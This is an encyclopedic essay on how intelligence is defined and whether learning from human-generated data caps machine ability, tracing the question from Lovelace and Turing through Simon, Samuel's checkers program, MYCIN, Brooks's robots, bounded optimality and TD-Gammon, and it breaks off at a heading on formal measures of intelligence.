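# Definitions of intelligence and whether human-generated data limits machine learning

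## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data or practice instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Large language models, the best-known systems of the 2020s, learn mainly from text that people wrote, such as books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. People can only write down what people know, so a system that learns from their writing might stop improving near the limit of human knowledge. It might also go beyond that limit. Researchers disagree about which will happen, and part of the disagreement is over what "intelligence" means, because the same system can look brilliant under one definition and inefficient under another.

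*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a preprint on language models and scientific data, states the pessimistic view in its barest form. It defines a boundary around a model using three things: the date of the newest item in the training data, the region of inputs and outputs that the data covers, and the correlations that the model's parameters encode. It claims that any output is a "recombination or interpolation" of patterns inside that boundary. But every new proof, including those that people find, recombines old symbols, so the claim cannot rule anything out without an account of which recombinations count as new.

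*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a more careful version of this worry. Systems that learn mainly from the products of human thought may stay within the concepts those products already contain. The researchers call this hypothesis the "abstraction barrier" and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They list the barrier as one of several possible bottlenecks and leave open how much it matters.

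*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view. Its first example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess far better than any of its programmers. Deep Blue shows that a machine can exceed its makers' skill, but it has little bearing on learning from text, because its strength came from examining possible continuations very fast. In the page's more relevant example, a hypothetical model has read everything written up to 1601 and must predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe enters in his journal. Brahe never found the law behind his numbers, but the model would predict them better if it found that law, so training would favour whatever parts of the model came closer to finding it.

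The two thought experiments concern nearly the same period but lead to opposite conclusions, largely because they assume different texts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a library of what people believed, whereas the Brahe example uses a table of measurements, which can contain patterns that its compiler never noticed. Human writing includes both kinds of material. Thought experiments can't settle the question, however, and the page with the Brahe example includes a caveat that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The example is meant to show only that nothing in principle prevents a model from surpassing its teacher.

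Both camps can accept that if a model only recombines patterns it has observed, those patterns limit it, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning will help. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) states this conditional, then disputes its premise. The camps still disagree about whether training on human text produces only recombination, and whether some other kind of training escapes the limit. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver, a central figure in DeepMind's game-playing programs, regards language models as limited because they rest on human knowledge, and is betting on learning by trial and error instead.

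### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. A reward is a number the agent receives that indicates how well it is doing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a child learning to ride a bicycle, who acts, wobbles and adjusts without being given a model of balance and friction.

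In the usual notation, the agent observes a state S_t at step t and chooses an action A_t. The environment then returns a reward R_{t+1} and a new state S_{t+1}, and the cycle repeats. In chess, the state is the board position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 0 after every move except the last, when a win brings +1 and a loss −1. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the game. Under this scheme, capturing a queen brings no reward in itself, and a blunder on move 12 may not affect the reward until the game ends on move 40. The agent has to work out which of its actions led to the final reward.

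Most environments, unlike chess, are only partly visible to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore gives the agent an internal state, a kind of running memory that it updates with each new observation and uses to pick its next action. A poker player, for example, needs an internal state to remember the betting.

The same loop fits a language model that answers questions. The observation is the question and the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the reward comes when the answer is complete. Genewein and colleagues include the reward function in the definition of an environment, along with how the environment changes over time, so anyone who builds an environment also chooses a standard of success.

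### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation means training a model to predict what people wrote or did. Two examples:

- A model reads "Water freezes at zero degrees" and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The human author wrote "Celsius", so training raises the probability of "Celsius".
- A model sees a chess position from a recorded game. The human player moved a knight, so training raises the probability of that knight move.

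The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what the person did. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. Suppose that in a certain chess position 60% of players recapture with a pawn and 40% with a knight. The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns exactly 0.6 and 0.4, whichever recapture wins more games, because the result of the game does not enter the formula. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the natural expectation that such a model, trained to match human data, has no obvious reason to outperform people at what those people were trying to do.

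*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses the term "expert" for the source that a model copies, which can be any experienced agent, including another program. Human knowledge can therefore reach a model indirectly, through a program that learned from humans.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, in which actions that earn a higher reward become more likely. Again two examples:

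- A chess program plays a game against itself. Training makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely.
- A language model writes eight answers to "What is 17 × 24?", and three of them end in 408. Training makes the working in those three more likely.

Neither case involves a human demonstration. The method does need some successes to start from, because if all eight answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model can't learn which to favor. Imitation often provides those first successes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this type of training, divides the later training of language models into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers. Preference tuning rewards it according to a second model that has learned people's preferences. The third kind rewards it according to a program, such as a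 test that runs the code it wrote. A single language model may go through all three after its initial training on human text.

### Verifiers and compute

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, a software test shows whether code returns the expected output, and a proof checker confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. Verifiers are useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Splitting 8,051 into two factors by hand takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how developers exploit this difference by having a model generate a large supply of mathematics problems, then training later models on the ones whose solutions check out.

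Verifiers differ in whether they can reward an answer that nobody already had. An answer key marks a response right if it matches what somebody wrote down beforehand, so it can reward a new method but not a new answer. A proof checker needs no stored answer, so it can accept a correct proof of a statement that no mathematician has managed to prove. A learned judge is closer to an answer key, since its standard comes from human opinion. Plenty of work has no verifier like an answer key or a proof checker. For example, no program can certify that an essay is insightful. Even where a verifier exists, it may be incomplete, as when faulty code passes the few tests its author wrote.

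Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Training compute and running compute are partly interchangeable. A chess program can play well because long training made it good at evaluating positions, or because it examines millions of positions before each move.

### What people supply

People contribute to a learning system in five ways, though a given system may use only some of them. The table compares a typical language model with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

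| Human input | A typical language model | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Books, web pages, code | None |
| Demonstrations | Sample answers written by people | None |
| Judgements | Ratings of which answer is better | None |
| Problems to solve | Exam questions, programming tasks | The game of Go |
| Verifiers or rules | Answer keys, software tests, proof checkers | The legal moves and the way to score a finished game |

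The page that offers the Brahe example says AlphaGo Zero used "no human data". That is correct for the first three rows, but the items in the last two came from people, and the program needed them. Without the rules, it could not have played against itself or determined the winner. Go is also a favorable case because its rules are short and complete, whereas nobody can write out the rules of biology in the same way.

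Similar wording turns up in claims about systems that do not exist yet. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, announce the venture firm Sequoia's investment in Silver's new company and promise a learner with no pre-training and no imitation, in "a world built to teach it". Text and demonstrations are absent from that description. Somebody still has to build the world and decide what it rewards, and those are human inputs as well. (People also design the learning algorithm, but they do so for every system, so it does not help to tell one from another.)

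### Three levels of surpassing people

"Better than humans" can mean at least three things. Suppose a model learns chess by imitating the games of amateurs whose ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, range from 1,000 to 2,000 and average 1,500.

If the model plays at 1,700, it beats the typical contributor, but many of the amateurs in the data could do the same. Beating the typical contributor is still useful, since most people who consult a doctor or a programmer want someone better than average.

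The model beats the best contributor to its data if it plays at 2,200. Every move it makes may be one that some amateur in the data would have found on a good day, with the model just finding such moves more reliably. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model surpasses the abilities of the experts who produced its data. A rating of 2,200 is still far below the world champion's. The human frontier is the best that any person knows or can do on a given matter at a given time. The best contributor to a data set is at that frontier only if the data includes the work of the best people.

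The model finds something no contributor knew if, for example, it discovers a forced win in an endgame that all of them thought was a draw, and the win works against every defence. If no chess player anywhere knew of the win, the model has also gone past the human frontier. Some mathematical results of 2026 may have done the same. Playing strength doesn't show whether a program has found something new. A program that plays poorly overall could find such a win by trying every continuation in one small endgame, and a program that beats everybody might use only known ideas.

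These levels describe outcomes but not their causes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes into skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Roughly, a model may filter out its sources' mistakes, pick the right source for each task, or combine what several sources know. The limit of human ability also moves, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence by comparing the machine with tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010. With unlimited tools, people could in theory build the superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

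### Why the definition of intelligence matters

Two learners might reach the same chess rating, one after 5,000 games and the other after 5 million. If only results count, they are equally intelligent. If the amount of data also counts, the first ranks higher because its sample efficiency is a thousand times better. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Counting compute could reverse that ranking if the first learner performs a vast number of operations on every game it studies.

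Published definitions differ on whether intelligence depends on the resources an agent uses. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and does not penalize computation, so no computer could run the agent with the highest possible score. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness. Under this definition, energy, time and memory always count, and the size of an enormous table of random entries does not add to its intelligence.

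The choice can change how we judge real systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys work on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle sets in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Its scores are already out of date, but it makes a distinction that is still useful. The systems it covers achieved "more with more", by using greater resources, and not "more with less", by finding a compact rule. Their progress looks rapid if we count only solved puzzles, but much smaller if we take into account the resources they used.

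A definition of intelligence that penalizes resource use must specify which resource. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, those rates make the same performance roughly 4.5 times cheaper after one year, so a system's cost in dollars can fall even if it still needs the same number of examples.

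## First answers from Lovelace to backgammon, 1843 to 1995

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Both questions are older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would read its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it, but Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the design in 1843. They include a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could carry out whatever people knew how to order it to perform, and its purpose was to make available what they already knew.

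Lovelace allowed that the engine could produce numbers no person had, but denied that it could find new mathematical relations or methods. In another note she pointed out that nobody needs to have worked out a formula beforehand, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, but their values agreed exactly for only 101 and differed even in sign for 14. The engine would remove the part of this disagreement that came from faulty arithmetic.

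Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, took up Lovelace's remark a century later. He agreed that nothing she knew gave her reason to expect originality from a machine. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the engine could too, given the right program. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether any digital machine can originate something.

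Turing also considered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He traced the opposing intuition to the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, working out consequences would have no value. Turing did not expect this reply to persuade his critics, and surprise is weak evidence of originality. A program that prints the thousandth digit of π will surprise almost everybody, although it follows a method that people wrote down in full. Turing was more convincing when he remarked that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. A standard that denies originality to machines because they received everything from people would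 deny it to many scientists too.

### The child machine

Turing proposed building a machine that learns. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to hold a typed conversation well enough for a questioner to mistake it for a person. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years. It seemed easier to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

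Part of the education would use the basic method of reinforcement learning. Rewards would make the events that led up to them more likely to recur, and punishments would make the events shortly before them less likely to recur. Turing experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, a limit that still matters. He pictured a child who must learn the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions and receiving a blow for every "no".

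Arithmetic supports Turing's point. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit of information, and choosing one letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. If all letters were equally likely, a text of 1,500 letters would require about 7,000 signals. A pupil who already knew English would need far fewer, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. To make teaching more efficient, Turing wanted a second channel through which the human teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He did not claim that rewards could never lead a machine to the same knowledge.

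Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and thought this made Lovelace's formula look strange. People would know how to order the machine to learn without knowing what it would learn. That alone does not show that a pupil can overtake its teacher, but Turing also described learning as a search for a form of behavior that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion". If the criterion is the teacher's approval, the teacher's judgement limits what the pupil can be rewarded for, whereas a pupil rewarded for winning at checkers can earn rewards for moves the teacher would have called mistakes.

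### Search under limits

A search can succeed in principle and still take longer than anyone can wait. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), made that cost part of the theory of choice. Economists at the time usually assumed that a rational person lists every available action, attaches a probability to each of its outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected value:

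V(a) = Σ P_a(s) × V(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P_a(s) is the probability of s if the person takes action a, V(s) is the value of s, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do or could perform this calculation in situations of any complexity. He proposed to treat limited computing ability as a constraint on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can run, and remarked that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin.

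One way to choose under such a constraint is to look for an outcome that is good enough. Simon's example is a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers come one at a time, he can take the first that reaches his price without estimating the probability of every later offer. This approach is usually called bounded rationality, though Simon did not use the term until 1957, according to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper.

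Simon also applied the idea to chess. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. He cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for clearly won positions and then checking the opponent's replies. He tried this on only two positions, but the reduction is so large that it would still be substantial even if his figures were far off.

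### A small game tree

The large number comes from repeated multiplication. Suppose each player in a game always has three legal moves. There are 9 possible sequences of two moves, 81 of four, and about 3.5 billion of twenty. In general, b choices per turn and d turns give b^d sequences. A computer must be three times as fast to look one move further ahead in this game in the same time.

Suppose a program looks just two moves ahead, at its own move and the opponent's reply. It gives each resulting position an estimated score, with higher scores better for the program.

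| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +9 | +6 | −2 |
| C | +1 | +8 | +2 | +1 |

Move B can lead to the highest-scoring position, +9, but a sensible opponent will choose the reply that leaves −2. The program should assume that the opponent will answer each move with the reply that is worst for it, and choose the move whose worst case is best, which is A. This procedure is called minimax. On a larger tree, the program starts with the scores at the far end and applies the same rule backward, one move at a time.

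The program stopped after two moves and estimated the scores in the table, rather than playing the nine positions to the end of the game. This estimate relies on a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but offers no guarantee. Another heuristic is to discard the least promising of the three moves at every turn. Over twenty moves, this reduces the number of sequences from 3.5 billion to about a million, but it fails whenever the discarded move was the winning one.

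Some shortcuts carry no such risk. Once the program has calculated that A guarantees +3, it can rule out B after scoring the first reply, which limits B to at most −2. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. The program chooses the same move after scoring five positions instead of nine. Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. With the moves in the best possible order, it would reduce the twenty-move tree to about 118,000 final positions, but the number would still grow exponentially with depth.

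### The heuristic search hypothesis

In 1976 Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell generalized from such experience in the heuristic search hypothesis. It holds that a system that works with symbols solves problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. A system with limited resources can't generate every candidate, so its intelligence shows in what it chooses to try next.

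Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. Their example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could substitute numbers for X until both sides agree, but somebody who knows algebra subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C. Newell and Simon counted both methods as search, though the second hardly branches. They held that a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search. On their account, intelligence exploits structure in the problem, so if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no system could do better than another except by luck.

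The hypothesis also answers an old puzzle about discovery. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something unknown, since they would not recognize it when they found it. Newell and Simon replied that a person can have a test for a solution (a verifier) without having the solution. The search can then find something that no teacher knew, unless the verifier is an answer key.

One of their own examples shows where the account was incomplete. The problem is to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A program could try arrangements for a very long time. A person may notice that the missing corners are the same color, and since every domino covers one square of each color, no covering exists. The difficulty is thinking of the colors. Newell and Simon admitted that finding a better representation of a problem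 was largely unexplored, and Genewein and colleagues' "abstraction barrier" concerns a similar step.

Newell and Simon misjudged one practical matter, the value of brute-force search in chess. Experiments with searching large trees had brought only modest results, so they thought the approach was much less promising than it had once seemed. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a great deal of fast search. Newell and Simon had noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, but searching so few suits the human brain, and a machine with different hardware had other good options.

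### A checkers program that learned from its own games

In ordinary game programs of the 1950s, the programmer decided how to score a position. Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a program for an IBM computer that adjusted this part for itself. It looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending, then chose by minimax. It scored the positions at the end of the search with a weighted sum:

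score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on some feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight. The program learned the size and sign of the weights. It also selected the 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, replacing unhelpful ones with others from the list.

Samuel's program learned by comparing two of its own estimates, so no person had to tell it which moves were good. Suppose that the formula gives the current position a score of +4, but a search several moves deep gives +9. The search takes more of the game into account, so the direct score was probably too low. The formula should then give more weight to features that pushed the score up and less to those that pulled it down. The program kept a running record of how each feature's contribution correlated with such errors and set the weights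 accordingly.

This method could fail because a formula that always gave the same score would agree perfectly with its own later estimates but be useless for playing. Samuel avoided this by fixing the piece-advantage term himself, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. This set the goal of learning but left the program to find how to reach it. He observed that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

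For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its scoring formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha lost repeatedly, usually three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, a drastic change made in case the formula was on the wrong track. In the first trial of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found it tricky but beatable, and by the end people called it a better-than-average player. It still had not learned to win a certain ending with two kings against one.

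In the paper's abstract, Samuel made a stronger claim, that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. This is plausible, but his evidence was mainly self-play results, comparisons with masters' recorded moves and the opinions of people who played the machine. Outplaying its author is also a modest achievement if the author is not an expert. Eight years later, Samuel reported great improvement in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but conceded that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Even so, his result contradicts the simplest reading of Lovelace's remark, that a program can be no better at a task than its programmer.

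The program had some human inputs, though fewer than a typical language model. Samuel wrote the rules, fixed the goal and drew up the list of features, but he refused to give it standard openings or other advice on how to play. He wanted the program to invent its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also could not program some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, because his attempts to define them had failed.

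### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

Researchers who built expert systems ran into the same obstacle on a larger scale. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and uses a general procedure to draw conclusions from them. Researchers at Stanford developed one called MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules was, in effect, that if an organism stains Gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. The program chained together several hundred such rules, prompted users for missing test results, and recommended antibiotics.

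Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped lead work on DENDRAL, an earlier expert system for chemistry, argued that these programs owed their power far more to their knowledge than to their reasoning procedure. To obtain that knowledge, a programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on sample cases, and showed the specialist the errors, and then the two revised the rules and tried again. The process was slow, partly because specialists often can't state what they know. A doctor may recognize a sick child at a glance without being able to list the signs. Each new field also needed new interviews. In the late 1970s Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of applied artificial intelligence.

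Feigenbaum's worry about how slowly knowledge travels from people into a machine is an early form of the human-data limit. The later worry is about what happens after a machine has absorbed everything that people wrote. Training on text makes the transfer much faster. It also captures some knowledge that no expert ever stated as a rule, since a model can pick up patterns from thousands of examples, but this does not mean the model can go beyond those examples.

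Expert systems sometimes did better than the people whose knowledge they contained. In a blind trial that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside specialists judged treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases are few, and the margin over the best specialist was small. Still, one would expect this result if a program applies pooled rules every time while a person sometimes forgets one, and this explanation involves no new medical knowledge.

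DENDRAL's successor, Meta-DENDRAL, was meant to do without the interviews. It took known molecules and their mass spectra, measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into, and searched for rules that connected the two. In 1976 its developers published rules it had found for several families of steroids, for which chemists had reported none before. Like Tycho Brahe's table of planetary positions, the data contained regularities that the people who recorded it had not noticed. Chemists still chose the molecules and specified which kinds of rule the program could consider, so human concepts limited the search.

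### Brooks's case against central models

Expert systems dealt with knowledge that specialists could put into words. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1991 that his colleagues should have started with perception and movement instead. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can see and move about in a changing world, while writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand years. Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. This timing is weak evidence, because the later steps may have come quickly only because of the earlier ones. But the robots of the time supported his view that perception was harder than it looked.

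A conventional robot worked in a cycle. It used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model, and then moved. If somebody shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks divided the control program into layers instead, each of which connected sensors to motors directly:

- The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things.
- The next made it wander about.
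- A further layer made it head for distant places it could see.

All the layers ran at once, though a higher layer could override a lower one, and no part of the program held a complete map. If the wandering layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description of its surroundings and keep it up to date.

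His group's robot Herbert used this approach to collect soda cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels had stopped turning, and its hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. The wheel controller did not have to send the arm a message, and no central program had to determine that the hand was around a can. The sequence looked purposeful to an observer, although each step was a response to what the sensors detected at that moment.

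Brooks's robots needed little computation, so they do well under a definition of intelligence that counts resources. They also used no text or demonstrations. But engineers had designed and tuned every layer by hand, so the robots still depended on people and could do only what they had been designed to do. Turing had suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and then having people teach it to understand English.

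Brooks's account has the most trouble with planning. Somebody who packs an umbrella because it will rain tomorrow in another city is responding to something they cannot sense. A chess player must consider positions that are not on the board. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, argued in a reply published the same year that much of human activity depends on concepts of things that are absent or merely possible. Brooks thought that only experiments could determine how much the layers could do. His group's robots walked, followed people and fetched cans, but they did not plan a journey. His theory is more convincing about which tasks can be done without planning, but it does not explain how adding more reflexes would enable a robot to plan.

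### Bounded optimality

Whether a robot should react at once or stop to think depends on how fast it can think and how long the world will wait. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built both considerations into a definition in 1995. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, in the same environment. In symbols:

l* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), with l taken from L_M

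M is a particular machine, with a given speed and memory. L_M is the set of all programs that can run on M. Agent(l, M) is the behavior that results when M runs program l. E is the environment, or class of environments, in which the agent acts, and U is the measure of success. V is the average success of the agent's behavior. "Argmax" means the program l with the highest V.

Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading their addresses. A new letter arrives every two seconds, and any letter still unread when the next one arrives goes to the wrong place. The first of three programs takes half a second per letter and gets 80% right, the second takes 1.8 seconds and gets 93% right, and the third would get 99% right but takes five seconds. (The figures are invented, though Russell and Subramanian also used mail sorting as an example.) The second program is the best, because it is more accurate than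 the first and the third never finishes in time. On a machine three times as fast, the third takes about 1.7 seconds and becomes the best.

The formula needs no separate penalty for computation because time spent computing already affects V through what the agent does and when. A definition that required the best possible action at each moment would favor a slow program even though the action it recommends comes too late. Russell and Subramanian evaluated programs instead of actions. Simon had asked people to settle for a satisfactory choice because finding the best one takes too much effort. Bounded optimality still requires the best program, but only among those the machine can run. Simon and Schaeffer (1992), in *The game of chess*, had come to a similar view that playing chess well means doing as well as possible with limited computing power.

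The formula accounts for time automatically, but it may account for other resources, such as electricity, only if U includes them. The two authors recognized that finding the best program is usually hopeless, so they defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine.

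Another difficulty is that bounded optimality does not measure how intelligent anything is. The best possible program for a thermostat's chip may be bounded-optimal, but nobody would call it intelligent. The definition gives a designer a target for given hardware, but it can't by itself rank a thermostat against a chess computer, because their hardware, environments and goals differ.

John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, later gave a shorter definition in an introduction for general readers. He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. This excludes advantages such as strength and money. If two robots run the same program and one has a longer arm, that robot can reach more shelves and achieve more goals, but it is no more intelligent. Intelligence under this definition also doesn't depend on how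 much computing power a program needs, so a program that needs a warehouse of computers could be as intelligent as one that runs on a wristwatch.

Newell and Simon, quoted in Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, made the limits explicit by requiring behavior suited to a system's ends "within some limits of speed and complexity". Wang goes further and defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under that definition, a machine with unlimited time would not need intelligence. Molina (2026) points out in *What Is an Intelligent System?* that when definitions are based on achieving goals, the measure of success changes with the task. Such definitions work best for tasks that have their own measure of success, as games do.

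### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM returned to Samuel's idea in the early 1990s with backgammon, in which two players race their pieces around a board by rolling dice. There are 21 different rolls, and each typically allows about 20 legal plays, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. A program therefore can't search far ahead and has to judge positions well.

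Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, did this with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights. The network took a position as input and estimated the probability of winning. To choose a play, the program tried each legal one and picked the position with the best estimate. It used the same network for both sides and learned from the games that resulted. After each turn, it changed the weights by this amount:

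Δw = α × (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k, summed over k = 1 to t

Y_t is the estimate at turn t, and Y_{t+1} is the estimate one turn later. ∇Y_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The number α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much credit or blame goes to earlier positions. This rule is called temporal-difference learning, and Richard Sutton gave it its general form in 1988.

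Suppose the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in one turn. The difference is +0.10, so the program raises its estimate for positions like the earlier one. With λ = 0.7, the position a turn before that gets 0.7 times the adjustment, the one before that 0.49 times, and so on. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (The real network also distinguished ordinary wins from gammons, which count double.) Samuel had relied on a fixed bonus for extra pieces to keep his program's estimates connected to the game. TD-Gammon used the final result instead, and over many games the result's influence spread back from the last positions to the first.

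The network began with random weights, and its first games could last hundreds or thousands of moves. Tesauro trained several versions and tested the later ones against leading players, including the former world champion Bill Robertie.

| Version | Self-play games in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | About level with the best earlier programs |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost by 13 points over 51 games against experts |
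| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost by 7 points over 38 games against experts |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost by 1 point over 40 games against Robertie |

Because of the dice, 40 games are a small sample, so the last result shows only that TD-Gammon was close to the level of the world's best players. The later versions also had human help beyond the rules. From version 1.0 onward, Tesauro included inputs for features that backgammon experts consider important, such as how well a position blocks the opponent, and from version 2.0 he added a short search.

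Version 0.0 is the most informative version for the question of human data because it had no such features. Its input was little more than the number of checkers on each point of the board. By learning from its own games, it equalled programs that included Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which he had trained to imitate the plays of human experts and had equipped with expert features. Somebody who played 20 games a day for 50 years would finish 365,000, about a quarter of the number version 2.1 played in training, so Robertie was far more sample-efficient.

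TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. With opening rolls such as 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, most experts used to "slot", which meant placing a single checker on an important point near home, where the opponent might hit it, and hoping to secure the point on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated the two checkers at the far end of the board. Experts tested its choices by playing the same positions out many times, largely agreed with them, and stopped slotting in tournaments for several of these rolls. They had known about the alternative for decades but thought it inferior, so TD-Gammon's contribution was to evaluate familiar moves more accurately than the best players in the world had.

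Backgammon may be unusually well suited to this method. The dice force a program into positions it would never have chosen, which varies its experience, and they eventually bring even badly played games to an end. Chess and Go have no dice, and self-play without human examples did not produce champion-level programs for them until the successors to DeepMind's AlphaGo, more than twenty years later.

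## Two formal measures of intelligence, 2000 to 2019

TD-Gammon and MYCIN both performed at about expert level, but we cannot tell from their results which was more intelligent, because one played backgammon and the other recommended antibiotics. To rank them, we need a measure that covers many tasks and weights each one. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published such a measure in 2007, based only on how well an agent performs. In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a rival measure that also accounts for how much knowledge and practice the agent needed.

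### Universal intelligence

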